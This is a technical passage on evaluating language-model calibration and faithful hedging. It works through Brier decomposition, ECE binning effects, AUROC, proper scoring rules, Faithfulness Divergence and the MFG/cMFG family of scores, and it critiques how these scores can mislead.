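Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is overall accuracy. With six right out of ten, it is 0.24 however the answers are worded. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between decisiveness and accuracy at each level of decisiveness. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. Model A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, while Model B's is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.09. Model B is slightly too cautious when its decisiveness is high and slightly too bold when it is low, which adds only 0.01 to its score. Separating its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones improves the score by lowering it 0.16.

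Raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare models that differ in accuracy, because they include the uncertainty term. A model that gets one question in ten right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.1 cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, yet its Brier score is 0.09, the same as Model B's. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, ran into this problem with a model whose performance in Chinese had collapsed. The model's Brier score improved, because low confidence suits answers that are nearly all wrong, but its ECE did not. The usual correction is the Brier skill score, 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty), which is 0 for a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. Model A and the model with one right answer in ten both score 0, and Model B scores 0.63.

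AUROC, in turn, misses miscalibration that ECE detects, because it depends only on the order of the decisiveness values. Halving every decisiveness value in Model B's answers, to 0.45 and 0.15, would leave its AUROC at 0.92 but raise its ECE to 0.30. In the 80-model study, Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores for rated hedges, so neither can replace the other. The two scores can also favor different methods. When Tao and colleagues asked a large Qwen3 model to hedge on SimpleQA, its hedges had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.70. Its word probabilities had a far worse ECE, 0.43, but a better AUROC, 0.78.

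Refusals can produce a high AUROC even when a model never hedges. For example, a model might decline 30 of 100 questions and answer the rest without hedging, getting 45 right and 25 wrong. AUROC over the 70 answers is 0.50. If the evaluator counts the refusals as wrong answers with a confidence of 0, it rises to 0.77. Evaluators should report both figures because the increase comes entirely from the refusals.

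### Proper scoring rules

The faithfulness formula, 1 minus the absolute gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, doesn't work if correctness replaces confidence. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the table shows the expected loss at four levels of decisiveness (*d*) under the absolute gap, the squared gap, and the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*d*) for a true claim and −ln(1 − *d*) for a false one.

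| Decisiveness | Absolute gap | Squared gap | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the absolute gap, a model does best on this claim by sounding completely certain. The expected loss is 0.7(1 − *d*) + 0.3*d*, or 0.7 − 0.4*d*, which keeps falling as decisiveness rises. In general, the model does best by sounding certain of whichever is more likely, the claim or its opposite. Among the ten-answer models, Model C, which doesn't hedge, would score 0.60 on "1 minus the gap", while calibrated Model A would score only 0.52. Model B could raise its score from 0.76 to 0.90 by exaggerating its 0.9s to 1.0 and its 0.3s to 0.

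A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. For a claim with probability *p* of being true, the expected squared gap is

*p*(1 − *d*)² + (1 − *p*)*d*² = (*d* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *d* = *p*. The absolute gap doesn't cause the same problem in the faithfulness score, because that score compares decisiveness with a probability, and the gap is zero when the two are equal.

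Models have a limited stock of hedges and may have no phrase for exactly 0.8. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, proves that its version of the Brier score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available confidence value closest to the true chance of being correct. The equation above implies the same for hedges. If readers take the available phrases to mean 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, a claim with an 80% chance of being true should get the 0.7 phrase, for a penalty of only 0.01.

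The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it works badly with judge-rated hedges. Judges commonly rate plain statements at exactly 1.0, and a single false statement with that rating makes the average penalty infinite. Evaluators can cap the ratings, but the result then depends heavily on the cap. The penalty for a false plain statement is 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999. The Brier score is the safer default because its penalty for an answer never exceeds 1.

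Errors in the decisiveness ratings also raise the Brier score. If they average zero and are unrelated to correctness, they add roughly the square of the typical error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's typical error on short answers was 0.14, which adds about 0.02. Flash-Lite's typical error when rating one text at a time was 0.33, which would add 0.11, enough to hide most of the difference between Models A and B.

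### How the bins change ECE

ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, and that choice sometimes reverses the conclusion. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models about stock-price movements that nobody could predict and examined the 257 cases in which a model committed to a probability. ECE was 0.079 with five bins, which would pass as decent calibration, but 0.211 with ten and 0.208 with fifteen, which would not.

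The most likely reason is that opposite errors cancelled. When the models put the probability of a price rise at 55–65%, prices rose 35% of the time. When they put it at 35–45%, prices rose 67% of the time. With five bins, everything from 0.4 to 0.6 falls into one bin, which averages probabilities that were too high with probabilities that were too low. As a simplified example, suppose 100 claims at 0.45 are true 65% of the time and 100 claims at 0.55 are true 35% of the time. In a shared bin, their average confidence is 0.50 and their accuracy is 50%, so ECE is 0. If the two groups are binned separately, each has a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy.

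Merging bins can therefore lower ECE but never raise it. If the errors all run in one direction, none of them cancel and merging changes nothing. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average decisiveness minus accuracy, however many bins there are. This may be why some studies find ECE quite stable. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's average ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with anything from 10 to 25 bins. Tao and colleagues' results for 80 models also barely changed when they switched to bins that adapt to the distribution of confidence. ECE is least stable for models whose average confidence is about right, which are the models an evaluator would most like to tell apart.

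Small samples push ECE upward. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have some gap in each bin by chance, and ECE counts gaps in both directions, so they don't cancel out. With ten bins and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a model would score about 0.07 on average with 200 answers and about 0.02 with 2,000. Adding bins increases this bias because each bin holds fewer answers.

Decisiveness usually clusters on a few values, so ECE can depend on whether each bin includes its lower or upper boundary. Judges tend to give round numbers, and with ten bins those numbers lie on the boundaries. Suppose 100 claims have a decisiveness of 0.75 and are true 90% of the time, and another 100 have a decisiveness of 0.80 and are true 60% of the time. If each bin includes its lower boundary, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.175. If each bin includes its upper boundary, they share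 a bin and ECE is 0.025.

Studies of numeric confidence show the same weakness. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of the stated confidence in its experiments fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. For GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test, ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 15 bins of equal width with bins that each hold the same number of answers. Switching to equal-count bins raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.123 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.075 to 0.156 for Claude Sonnet 5, both of which favored a few round numbers. ECE for Jev, a specialized classification model with almost continuous confidence values, only went from 0.157 to 0.154, so Sonnet went from clearly ahead of Jev to just behind it.

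Equal-sized bins are not always more accurate. If 600 of 1,000 answers have a decisiveness of 1.0, bins of 100 split these identical ratings arbitrarily among six bins, and each bin adds its own sampling noise to the score.

### Alternatives to fixed bins

The simplest remedy for clustered ratings is to give each distinct value its own bin. If a judge uses only 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the evaluator can list the number of answers and the accuracy at each value, which removes the boundary problem. The list is also more useful than the ECE calculated from it. Each value needs enough answers for this to work, say 100 or more.

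For ratings with many distinct values, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used an existing method called ECESweep. It starts with two bins and keeps adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The number of bins therefore depends on the data, and nobody can choose it to make the score look better. But the method is based on the assumption that firmer claims are true more often. In Aggarwal's data they were true less often, so accuracy would fall between the first two bins and the condition for adding more would not be met.

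Smoothing estimates accuracy without bins. To estimate accuracy at a decisiveness of 0.7, the evaluator averages the correctness of all answers, giving the most weight to those rated near 0.7. Terranova and colleagues compared smoothed and binned curves for eight languages. They concluded that the sharp jumps in the binned curves were largely artifacts of very few answers at low confidence, and that the smoothed curves were much more stable. They also treated each hedge as a spread of possible confidence values instead of a single point, which suits hedges because readers interpret them differently. The evaluator must still choose the width of the smoothing window, and opposite errors can cancel out in a wide window just as they do in a wide bin.

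Isotonic regression needs no window. It finds the best-fitting step function from decisiveness to accuracy that never decreases. If claims at 0.5 are true 70% of the time and the same number of claims at 0.8 are true 60% of the time, it pools them and assigns 65% to both. The evaluator then recalculates the Brier score with the fitted values. The drop in the score is the miscalibration, and the uncertainty term minus the new score is the discrimination. For Model B, the fitted values are 0.2 and 1.0 and the new Brier score is 0.08, so miscalibration is 0.01 and discrimination is 0.16, as before.

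Aggarwal used this version, known as the CORP decomposition, and found a miscalibration of 0.039, a discrimination of 0.008 and an uncertainty of 0.250. The Brier skill score was −0.124, so the models would have done better by always stating the base rate. These results are much stronger evidence of bad calibration than three conflicting ECE values. AUROC was 0.346, well below chance, which means the probabilities did carry information about the outcomes, but in the wrong direction. The decomposition hides this because it fits a curve that cannot go down, which flattens a reversed pattern and records it as almost no discrimination. Reporting AUROC next to the decomposition, as Aggarwal did, reveals the reversal.

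Aggarwal computed the confidence interval for that AUROC, 0.280 to 0.413, by repeatedly resampling whole cases instead of single answers, because all 12 models answered about the same events. The same precaution applies when one reply yields several assertions or several prompts reuse the same questions. Treating such results as independent makes the interval too narrow.

### Faithfulness Divergence

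All the scores so far use one decisiveness value for each assertion. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead scores the whole spread of readers' ratings, represented by a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The paper calls its measure Faithfulness Divergence, but uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the correct answer. The measure does not use the model's intrinsic confidence, so its results are not comparable with the faithfulness scores of Yona and colleagues.

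The measure treats the readers' ratings as a prior belief and asks how much that belief would have to change once the readers learned whether the answer was right. A correct answer adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by the concentration α + β:

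FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

A wrong answer therefore costs most when readers were both confident and in close agreement. To test this, the researchers picked four groups of answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to questions from the SQuAD 2.0 benchmark:

| Group | Average confidence | Concentration | FD | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, high confidence, high agreement | 0.81 | 25.8 | 2.93 | 0.68 |
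| right, low confidence, high agreement | 0.45 | 6.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| wrong, high confidence, low agreement | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| right, low confidence, low agreement | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

FD produced the order the researchers expected, and the Brier score, the logarithmic score and the unweighted KL divergence did not. But that order already assumes that agreement among readers should amplify surprise, which is the idea behind the formula. The test therefore confirms that the formula does what its designers intended, but leaves open whether that is desirable. In the middle rows, FD ranks a right answer that readers put at 0.45 below a wrong answer that they put at 0.66. Most people who rely on a chatbot would probably rank them the other way round.

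The paper states that FD is a diagnostic and not a proper scoring rule. A short calculation shows how far from proper it is. As agreement among readers grows, FD approaches

(*y* − *m*)² ÷ (2*m*(1 − *m*))

where *m* is the average confidence. This is a squared error divided by a quantity that shrinks as *m* nears 0 or 1, so the penalty for a confident mistake grows very steeply. The value of *m* with the lowest expected loss has odds equal to the square root of the true odds. For a claim with a 90% chance of being true, the true odds are 9 to 1, so the best odds are 3 to 1, or *m* = 0.75. The exact formula gives nearly the same answer at a concentration of 20:

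| Average confidence | Expected FD, concentration 20 | Expected FD, limit | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

A model that conveyed its true 0.9 chance of being correct would score much worse than one that understated it. A model could also improve its score by confusing its readers, because lowering the concentration from 20 to 1 while holding the average at 0.9 cuts the expected FD from 0.46 to 0.18.

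Unhedged answers cause the most serious practical problem. When all nine ratings of an answer are at the maximum, the paper's fitting procedure sets α to 9 and β to one millionth. If the answer is wrong, its FD is about 119, compared with 3.7 if all nine ratings were 0.9. One unhedged mistake can outweigh thirty slightly hedged ones, and the 119 depends on the arbitrary choice of one millionth. Reports of a dataset's average FD should include the median and a count of such cases.

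The paper's main result still holds. Rewriting answers with better-matched hedges improved both FD and ECE, but the ECE improvement, of up to 58%, is the stronger evidence because softer wording alone could explain some of the fall in FD.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

A developer may want to know what would happen if the system withheld its less confident answers. Yona and colleagues (2026) recommend plotting this as a utility-error curve. The evaluator sets a confidence threshold, withholds every answer below it, and records the share of all questions answered correctly (utility) and the share answered wrongly (error). Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 traces the curve.

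For the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% cost 52% of the correct answers, they drew 25,000 confidence scores from two overlapping Beta distributions, Beta(1.8, 1.0) for correct answers and Beta(1.0, 1.3) for wrong ones, and recalibrated them until the smoothed calibration error was only about 0.014. The cost therefore comes from weak discrimination, not miscalibration. Other points on the curve follow from the same distributions, which put the cost of the 5% target at 54%, close to the simulated figure:

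| Wrong answers per 100 questions | Correct answers withheld | Correct answers given per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 75 | 25% |
| 20 | 4% | 72 | 22% |
| 15 | 13% | 65 | 19% |
| 10 | 29% | 53 | 16% |
| 5 | 54% | 35 | 13% |
| 1 | 85% | 11 | 8% |

The first few errors can be removed by withholding few correct answers, but the number withheld rises steeply for the last few. The final column is also important because the 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including the withheld ones. At that rate, about one in eight of the answers that users see would still be wrong, rather than one in twenty. Reducing that to one in twenty would mean withholding roughly 97% of the correct answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near full confidence, so it is an illustration, not a forecast for any real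 model.

Two models with the same AUROC can have very different curves. Suppose both get 75 of 100 questions right. The first gives 42% of its wrong answers lower confidence than all its other answers, and among those others its confidence is unrelated to correctness. The second gives 42% of its correct answers higher confidence than all its other answers, and again confidence is unrelated to correctness among the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers to 15% of all questions, the first model doesn't have to withhold any correct answers, while the second has to withhold 23% of them. To reduce wrong answers to 5%, the first has to withhold 66% of its correct answers and the second 46%. The better model therefore depends on how many errors are acceptable in the application, and AUROC alone isn't enough to choose between them.

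When decisiveness is the confidence signal, the curve has only as many real points as there are distinct ratings. Model A's answers all have the same rating, so the only options are to keep all ten or none. Model B's ratings also allow keeping only the five firm answers, which removes all four errors and one correct answer. A smooth line between these points would suggest thresholds that the model's wording does not provide.

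## Scoring decisiveness against the model's own confidence, and averaging over datasets

An evaluator who judges by consistency can score a single assertion by the gap |*d* − *c*| between its decisiveness, *d*, and the model's intrinsic confidence, *c*. Combining these gaps into one score for a dataset is harder. Researchers have proposed three ways to do it, each meant to fix a fault in the one before.

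### From one gap to one dataset

Yona and colleagues define the faithfulness of an answer with *n* assertions as 1 minus the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − Σ |*d* − *c*| ÷ *n*, summed over the answer's assertions

Liu and colleagues print four replies that GPT-4o-Mini gave to PopQA questions when told to hedge if uncertain. They chose two as examples of good alignment and two of poor alignment.

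| Question | Reply (last one shortened) | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of *The Wars* | "Timothy Findley." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Screenwriter of *Partner* | "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Producer of *Yuva* | "A.R. Rahman." | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Author of *The New Troy* | "The author of The New Troy is uncertain" | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

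The third reply needed a hedge and did not have one. The fourth is an evasion that the extraction step failed to catch, so it looks like needless hedging. Nearly all of the repeated replies were also evasions, so the judge found them consistent and the model was scored as fully confident in a claim it never made.

Opposite errors within an answer cannot cancel out. If an answer overstates one claim by 0.3 and understates another by 0.3, its faithfulness is 0.70. Comparing the answer's average decisiveness with its average confidence would instead give a perfect 1.0.

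In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to state a numerical confidence after each sentence. They score answers differently, by the share of sentences whose gap is below a threshold. This is easy to explain, but the average gap is better for evaluation. A sentence just over the threshold counts the same as one with the largest possible gap. The score is also sensitive to sampling error. With a threshold of 0.1 and 20 repeats, only about half of perfectly faithful sentences with a true confidence of 0.5 would pass.

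Mean faithful generation, or MFG, is the plain average over the *N* answers in a dataset:

MFG = Σ faithfulness ÷ *N*, summed over answers

The four replies above have an MFG of 0.65. (Gani and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "mean faithfulness gap", but higher is still better.) MFG describes the average answer, which evaluators often want to know. It is less suitable for comparing models because, as Yona and colleagues point out in a footnote, a model that never hedges has an MFG equal to its mean confidence. Suppose such a model has a confidence of 1.0 in 900 answers and 0.3 in the other 100. Its MFG is 0.93. A second model has confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 and hedges in every answer, with its decisiveness always off by 0.15, so its MFG is 0.85. The first model scores higher, even though it never hedges, because its questions were easy for it.

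Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, removes this advantage by giving every level of confidence the same weight. The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bands of equal width, averages faithfulness within each band, and then averages the ten results:

cMFG = Σ (mean faithfulness in the band) ÷ 10, summed over bands

The answers of the model that never hedges fall in only two bands, with averages of 1.0 and 0.3. If the evaluator ignores the eight empty bands, the model's cMFG is 0.65, below its MFG of 0.93.

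The "10 equally-sized bins" in the 2024 description must be bands of equal width, although the phrase could also mean bands with equal numbers of answers. If every band held the same number of answers and had the same weight, every answer would count equally and cMFG would be identical to MFG. An evaluator who uses a standard equal-count binning function would therefore report MFG as cMFG.

### What a model can score without tracking its confidence

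Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG. They say a model can reach it by always answering decisively or by answering with a random level of decisiveness, both of which are unrelated to its confidence. They are right about always answering decisively. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *d* is always 1, faithfulness equals confidence, which averages 0.5.

The second half is true only if the random level is always 0 or 1. For a constant decisiveness *d*, the average gap over evenly spread confidence is (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) ÷ 2, so

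cMFG = 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*)

This is 0.50 at *d* = 1, 0.66 at 0.8 and 0.75 at 0.5. A model that worded every answer as a coin toss would score 0.75. If decisiveness varies but has no relation to confidence, the baseline depends on its mean, *m*, and variance, *v*:

cMFG = 0.5 + *m*(1 − *m*) − *v*

Decisiveness drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, which gives a cMFG of 0.67. Hedging that carries no information can therefore produce any cMFG from 0.50 to 0.75.

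The next table shows cMFG scores for eight rules for wording answers. The third column shows the score after randomly shuffling the decisiveness values among the answers, which keeps the model's mix of hedges but removes any link to confidence. The last column is the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which is undefined when every answer has the same decisiveness.

| Decisiveness | cMFG | cMFG after shuffling | Rank correlation |
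|---|---|---|---|
| always 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 1 minus confidence | 0.50 | 0.67 | −1 |
| random, 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as confidence rises | 0.70 | 0.75 | −1 |
| rises from 0.6 to 1.0 as confidence rises | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1 |
| always 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | none |
| always 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |
| equal to confidence | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 |

Three very different models score about 0.70. The first model's wording ranks its answers perfectly by confidence but is too decisive for the low-confidence ones, so a reader could still learn a lot from it. The second uses the same hedge everywhere, so a reader could learn nothing from its wording. The third hedges slightly more when it is more confident, which would mislead a reader about which answers it is more confident in. Hedging that is exactly backwards, with decisiveness equal to 1 minus confidence, scores the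 same as never hedging.

A cMFG of 0.70 is therefore not evidence that a model's wording tracks its confidence. Yona and colleagues' highest score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra when it was told to hedge, even though decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. Gani and colleagues found a similar combination of score and correlation in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. With confidence estimated by resampling, two models averaged 0.66 and 0.67 on a successor to cMFG, but the rank correlation over whole pieces of reasoning, averaged across models, tasks and prompts, was only 0.10.

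Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one shows how much of the score comes from decisiveness tracking confidence. In the table, the difference is +0.05 for the model that orders its answers perfectly and −0.05 for the one that orders them backwards. The shuffle takes one line of code and needs no new answers. The rank correlation shows whether decisiveness rises or falls with confidence and how consistently, but not by how much, since it would still be 1 if decisiveness only rose from 0.98 to 1.0. Any report of a faithfulness score should include both measures.

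Small differences near 0.5 can also arise without any hedging. With ordinary prompts, the models in the 2024 study never hedged, so they should all have scored 0.50, but their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When *d* is always 1, cMFG is the average of the bands' mean confidences. If all ten bands contain answers, it can range from 0.45 to 0.55, depending on where the answers fall within each band.

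The choice of which band includes a boundary value can by itself change the score of a model that never hedges. With 20 repeats, confidence moves in steps of 0.05. Suppose almost all answers in the top band have a confidence of 1.0, and answers in each of the other bands are spread evenly over its possible values. The model then scores about 0.48 if each band includes its lower boundary, and about 0.53 if each includes its upper one. GPT-4's 0.57 on Natural Questions is too high for a model with answers in all ten bands and a decisiveness of 1 throughout, so probably some bands were empty or the judge rated a few unhedged answers below 1.

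### Models that use only part of the scale

cMFG was designed for confidence that covers the whole range, and many models have no answers at all in the lower bands. Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0. Four bands contain answers and six are empty. The evaluator can skip the empty bands, or fill them with 0.5 as a neutral value, or leave them at 0, which is what happens if a script adds up the bands and divides by ten. The table shows the results for three ways of wording the answers.

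| Wording | Empty bands count as 0 | Empty bands count as 0.5 | Empty bands skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfectly faithful | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| always 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| always 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Filling the empty confidence bands lowers a perfect model's score to 0.70 or 0.40 because none of its answers fall in those bands. It also shrinks the difference between perfect hedging and no hedging from 0.20 to 0.08. Skipping the empty bands avoids both problems, but then each model's average covers a different range of confidence.

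Skipping empty bands also means that a single answer can change the score a lot. If the perfect model gives one more answer, a firm one with a confidence of 0.05, that answer is alone in a fifth band, whose average is therefore 0.05. The model's cMFG falls from 1.00 to 0.81, whether it gave 50 other answers or 5,000.

Sampling error makes thin bands common. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a true confidence of 0.5 and expresses 0.5 confidence in each. With 20 repeats per answer, a few of the confidence estimates will fall near 0.2 or 0.8 by chance. These have the largest apparent gaps, and their bands count as much as the crowded ones in the middle. The model's MFG would be about 0.91 and its cMFG about 0.82, even though its wording matches its true confidence exactly.

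Gani and colleagues designed cMFG* to deal with empty and thin bands. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bands with equal numbers of answers. The edge between two bands lies halfway between the last answer in one and the first in the next, and the outer edges are the lowest and highest confidence observed. Each band's weight is its width:

cMFG* = Σ (band width × mean faithfulness in the band) ÷ Σ band width

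Here is a small example with six unhedged answers in three bands:

| Confidence of the answers | Band | Width | Mean faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.925 | 0.175 | 0.85 |
| 0.95, 1.00 | 0.925 to 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.975 |

MFG is 0.81 because most of the answers have high confidence. cMFG* is 0.74, close to 0.75, the middle of the range the model uses. No band can be empty, and each average is taken over the same number of answers.

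For the model with confidence between 0.6 and 1.0, cMFG* gives 1.0 for perfect hedging, but it also gives 0.9 for a constant decisiveness of 0.8 and 0.8 for never hedging. If confidence is spread evenly from *a* to *b*, never hedging scores (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2. The best constant decisiveness scores 1 − (*b* − *a*) ÷ 4, which approaches a perfect score as the range narrows.

A high cMFG* may therefore reflect the range of confidence more than the wording. In the study by Gani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, with confidence estimated from its internal states. Its mean decisiveness was 0.97, so it hardly hedged. If its confidence ranged from 0.85 to 1.0, never hedging would have scored about 0.93.

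No single number can serve as the baseline for these scores. The evaluator has to compute one for each model and dataset, by replacing every decisiveness value with the same constant and rescoring. The best constant is easy to find by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The result then converts to a skill score, like the one for the Brier score:

skill = (score − best constant's score) ÷ (1 − best constant's score)

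On the range from 0.6 to 1.0, a cMFG* of 0.92 has a skill of 0.2. On the full range, a cMFG of 0.70 has a skill of −0.2. Sampling and rating errors will keep the skill below 1 even when the wording is perfect.

### Two weaknesses of cMFG*

Width weighting has its own problem with outliers. Suppose 999 answers have confidence spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.0, one has 0.1, and the model never hedges. Without the outlier, cMFG* is 0.90. With it, the lowest of ten bands stretches from 0.1 to about 0.82 and gets 80% of the total weight, although 99 of its 100 answers have confidence of at least 0.8. The score falls to 0.82. Manually merging bands that contain few answers in ordinary cMFG has the same effect if the evaluator weights the merged band by its width, because a few answers clustered together then determine the score for a wide, nearly empty part of the scale.

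Ties cause the opposite problem, a loss of weight. Gani and colleagues average confidence over many reasoning steps, so exact ties should be rare in their data. With 20 repeats of a short answer, confidence can take only 21 values, and a large share of answers often have a confidence of exactly 1.0. A band made up entirely of these answers has zero width, so it gets no weight.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 1.0 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and its confidence in the other 400 is spread evenly over the rest of the scale. Its wording matches its confidence perfectly in the 400, but it hedges all 600 certain answers down to a decisiveness of 0.5. Most people would call this a bad failure, because most of its answers sound like guesses when they are not. MFG is 0.70. The ten-band cMFG is about 0.95, since the error affects only one band. cMFG* is about 0.99, because five of the six bands of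 certain answers have no width and the sixth is only 0.025 wide.

Both conditional scores therefore barely change when a model hedges too much on answers it is certain of, which may be the main problem users notice when a model starts to hedge. MFG readily reflects this. Its dependence on the mix of confidence levels makes it less suitable for comparing models but useful for describing what users see.

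The most defensible way to compare two models with cMFG is to use only the bands in which both have enough answers, say 20 or more, and to report which bands those are. Both models then have the same range and nearly the same constant baselines. The score should appear with MFG and the number of answers in every band, so that readers can see what the comparison left out.

### Declined questions

Yona et al. and Liu et al. exclude questions the model declines to answer from their scores, so a model can score higher by declining hard questions, without changing how it words its other answers.

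Suppose a model never hedges and has a confidence of 0.95 on 700 questions and 0.40 on 300 harder ones.

| Hard questions declined | Answers scored | MFG | cMFG, empty bands skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

MFG rises steadily as the model declines more. cMFG stays the same until the last hard answer disappears and leaves its band empty, then jumps by 0.28. Under cMFG*, the range of confidence would shrink in the same way. A model that declines what it doesn't know may well be more useful than one that guesses firmly, but declining is a different skill from hedging, and a faithfulness score should not count it as hedging.

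The first of two useful checks is to compare models, or prompts, only on the questions that all of them answered. This matters most when testing an instruction to express uncertainty, because the instruction itself may increase punts. The shared questions tend to be easier than the full set, so the evaluator should also report how many questions the comparison leaves out.

The second check puts bounds on MFG by counting every declined question first as 0 and then as 1. With 200 of 1,000 questions declined, an MFG of 0.88 could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.91 over the full set. Liu and colleagues report a highest punt rate of 5%, at which an MFG of 0.60 would have bounds of 0.57 and 0.62. Bounds for cMFG can be much wider, because the missing answers may belong in bands with few answers.

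### Combining several datasets

An evaluation with several datasets also has to average across them. Weighting every dataset equally measures performance on a typical dataset, while pooling all answers measures performance on a typical question. If a model has an MFG of 0.55 on a dataset of 3,000 questions and 0.85 on one of 200, the equal-weight average is 0.70 and the pooled average is 0.57. Neither predicts what users will see unless the datasets resemble their questions. If an evaluator knows roughly what people will ask, weighting the datasets to match that mix is better than either.

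For cMFG, pooling also changes which confidence bands contain answers. Suppose a model never hedges, and its confidence is above 0.5 on one dataset and below 0.5 on another. If empty bands count as 0, it scores 0.38 and 0.13, an average of 0.25. Pooling the answers fills all ten bands and raises the score to 0.50. But the upper bands contain only answers from the first dataset and the lower bands only answers from the second, so the pooled score mixes the effect of confidence with every other difference between the datasets.

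Liu and Cohan faced a similar choice when they measured how well hedges predicted confidence. To keep common hedges from dominating, they averaged over hedges first and then over datasets, so a hedge that a model used ten times counted as much as one it used hundreds of times. They also report versions weighted by sentence and by response, which is good practice whenever the weights are debatable.

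#### One dataset at zero

Liu and colleagues give ten datasets equal weight when they average cMFG. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-Mini scored between 0.44 and 0.53 on nine of them and 0.00 on HaluEval, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer contains made-up content. Excluding HaluEval raises the average from 0.45 to 0.50.

The same dataset affects the ranking of models. The next table uses the best prompt for each model and dataset, as the paper's main results do.

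| Model | HaluEval | Average of all ten | Average without HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash moves from just behind the two open models to clearly ahead of them, so its ranking on hedging depends on a zero that probably has little to do with hedging.

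A cMFG of 0.00 is impossible when all ten bands are occupied. A model that gave every answer the least faithful wording, with a decisiveness of 1 when its confidence was below 0.5 and 0 when it was above, would still average about 0.25. The average could not be below 0.20, wherever the answers fell within the bands. A score of 0.00 therefore means that either every scored answer was as unfaithful as possible or empty bands counted as 0.

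The second explanation fits the other results better. Across the five prompts, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.00 on HaluEval three times and 0.10 twice, and 0.10 is exactly the average of one perfect band and nine zeros. Tulu3-70B, another open model, scored 0.17 on SciQ with an ordinary prompt. If it hardly hedged and the evaluators skipped empty bands, its average confidence across the occupied bands would have to be about 0.17, which is hard to believe for a large model on school science questions. If it used only the top two bands and the other eight counted as 0, we would expect a score of about 0.18.

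The scores of 0.00 must have another cause, possibly an extraction step that found no usable claims. HaluEval calls for a short verdict, and the extraction prompt does not include the question, so the judge can extract very little from a bare "Yes". All of this is inference from the published numbers. Anyone reusing the averages should check the released code to see what value it gives an empty band, how it handles a reply with no extracted assertion, and whether it divides by ten or by the number of occupied bands.

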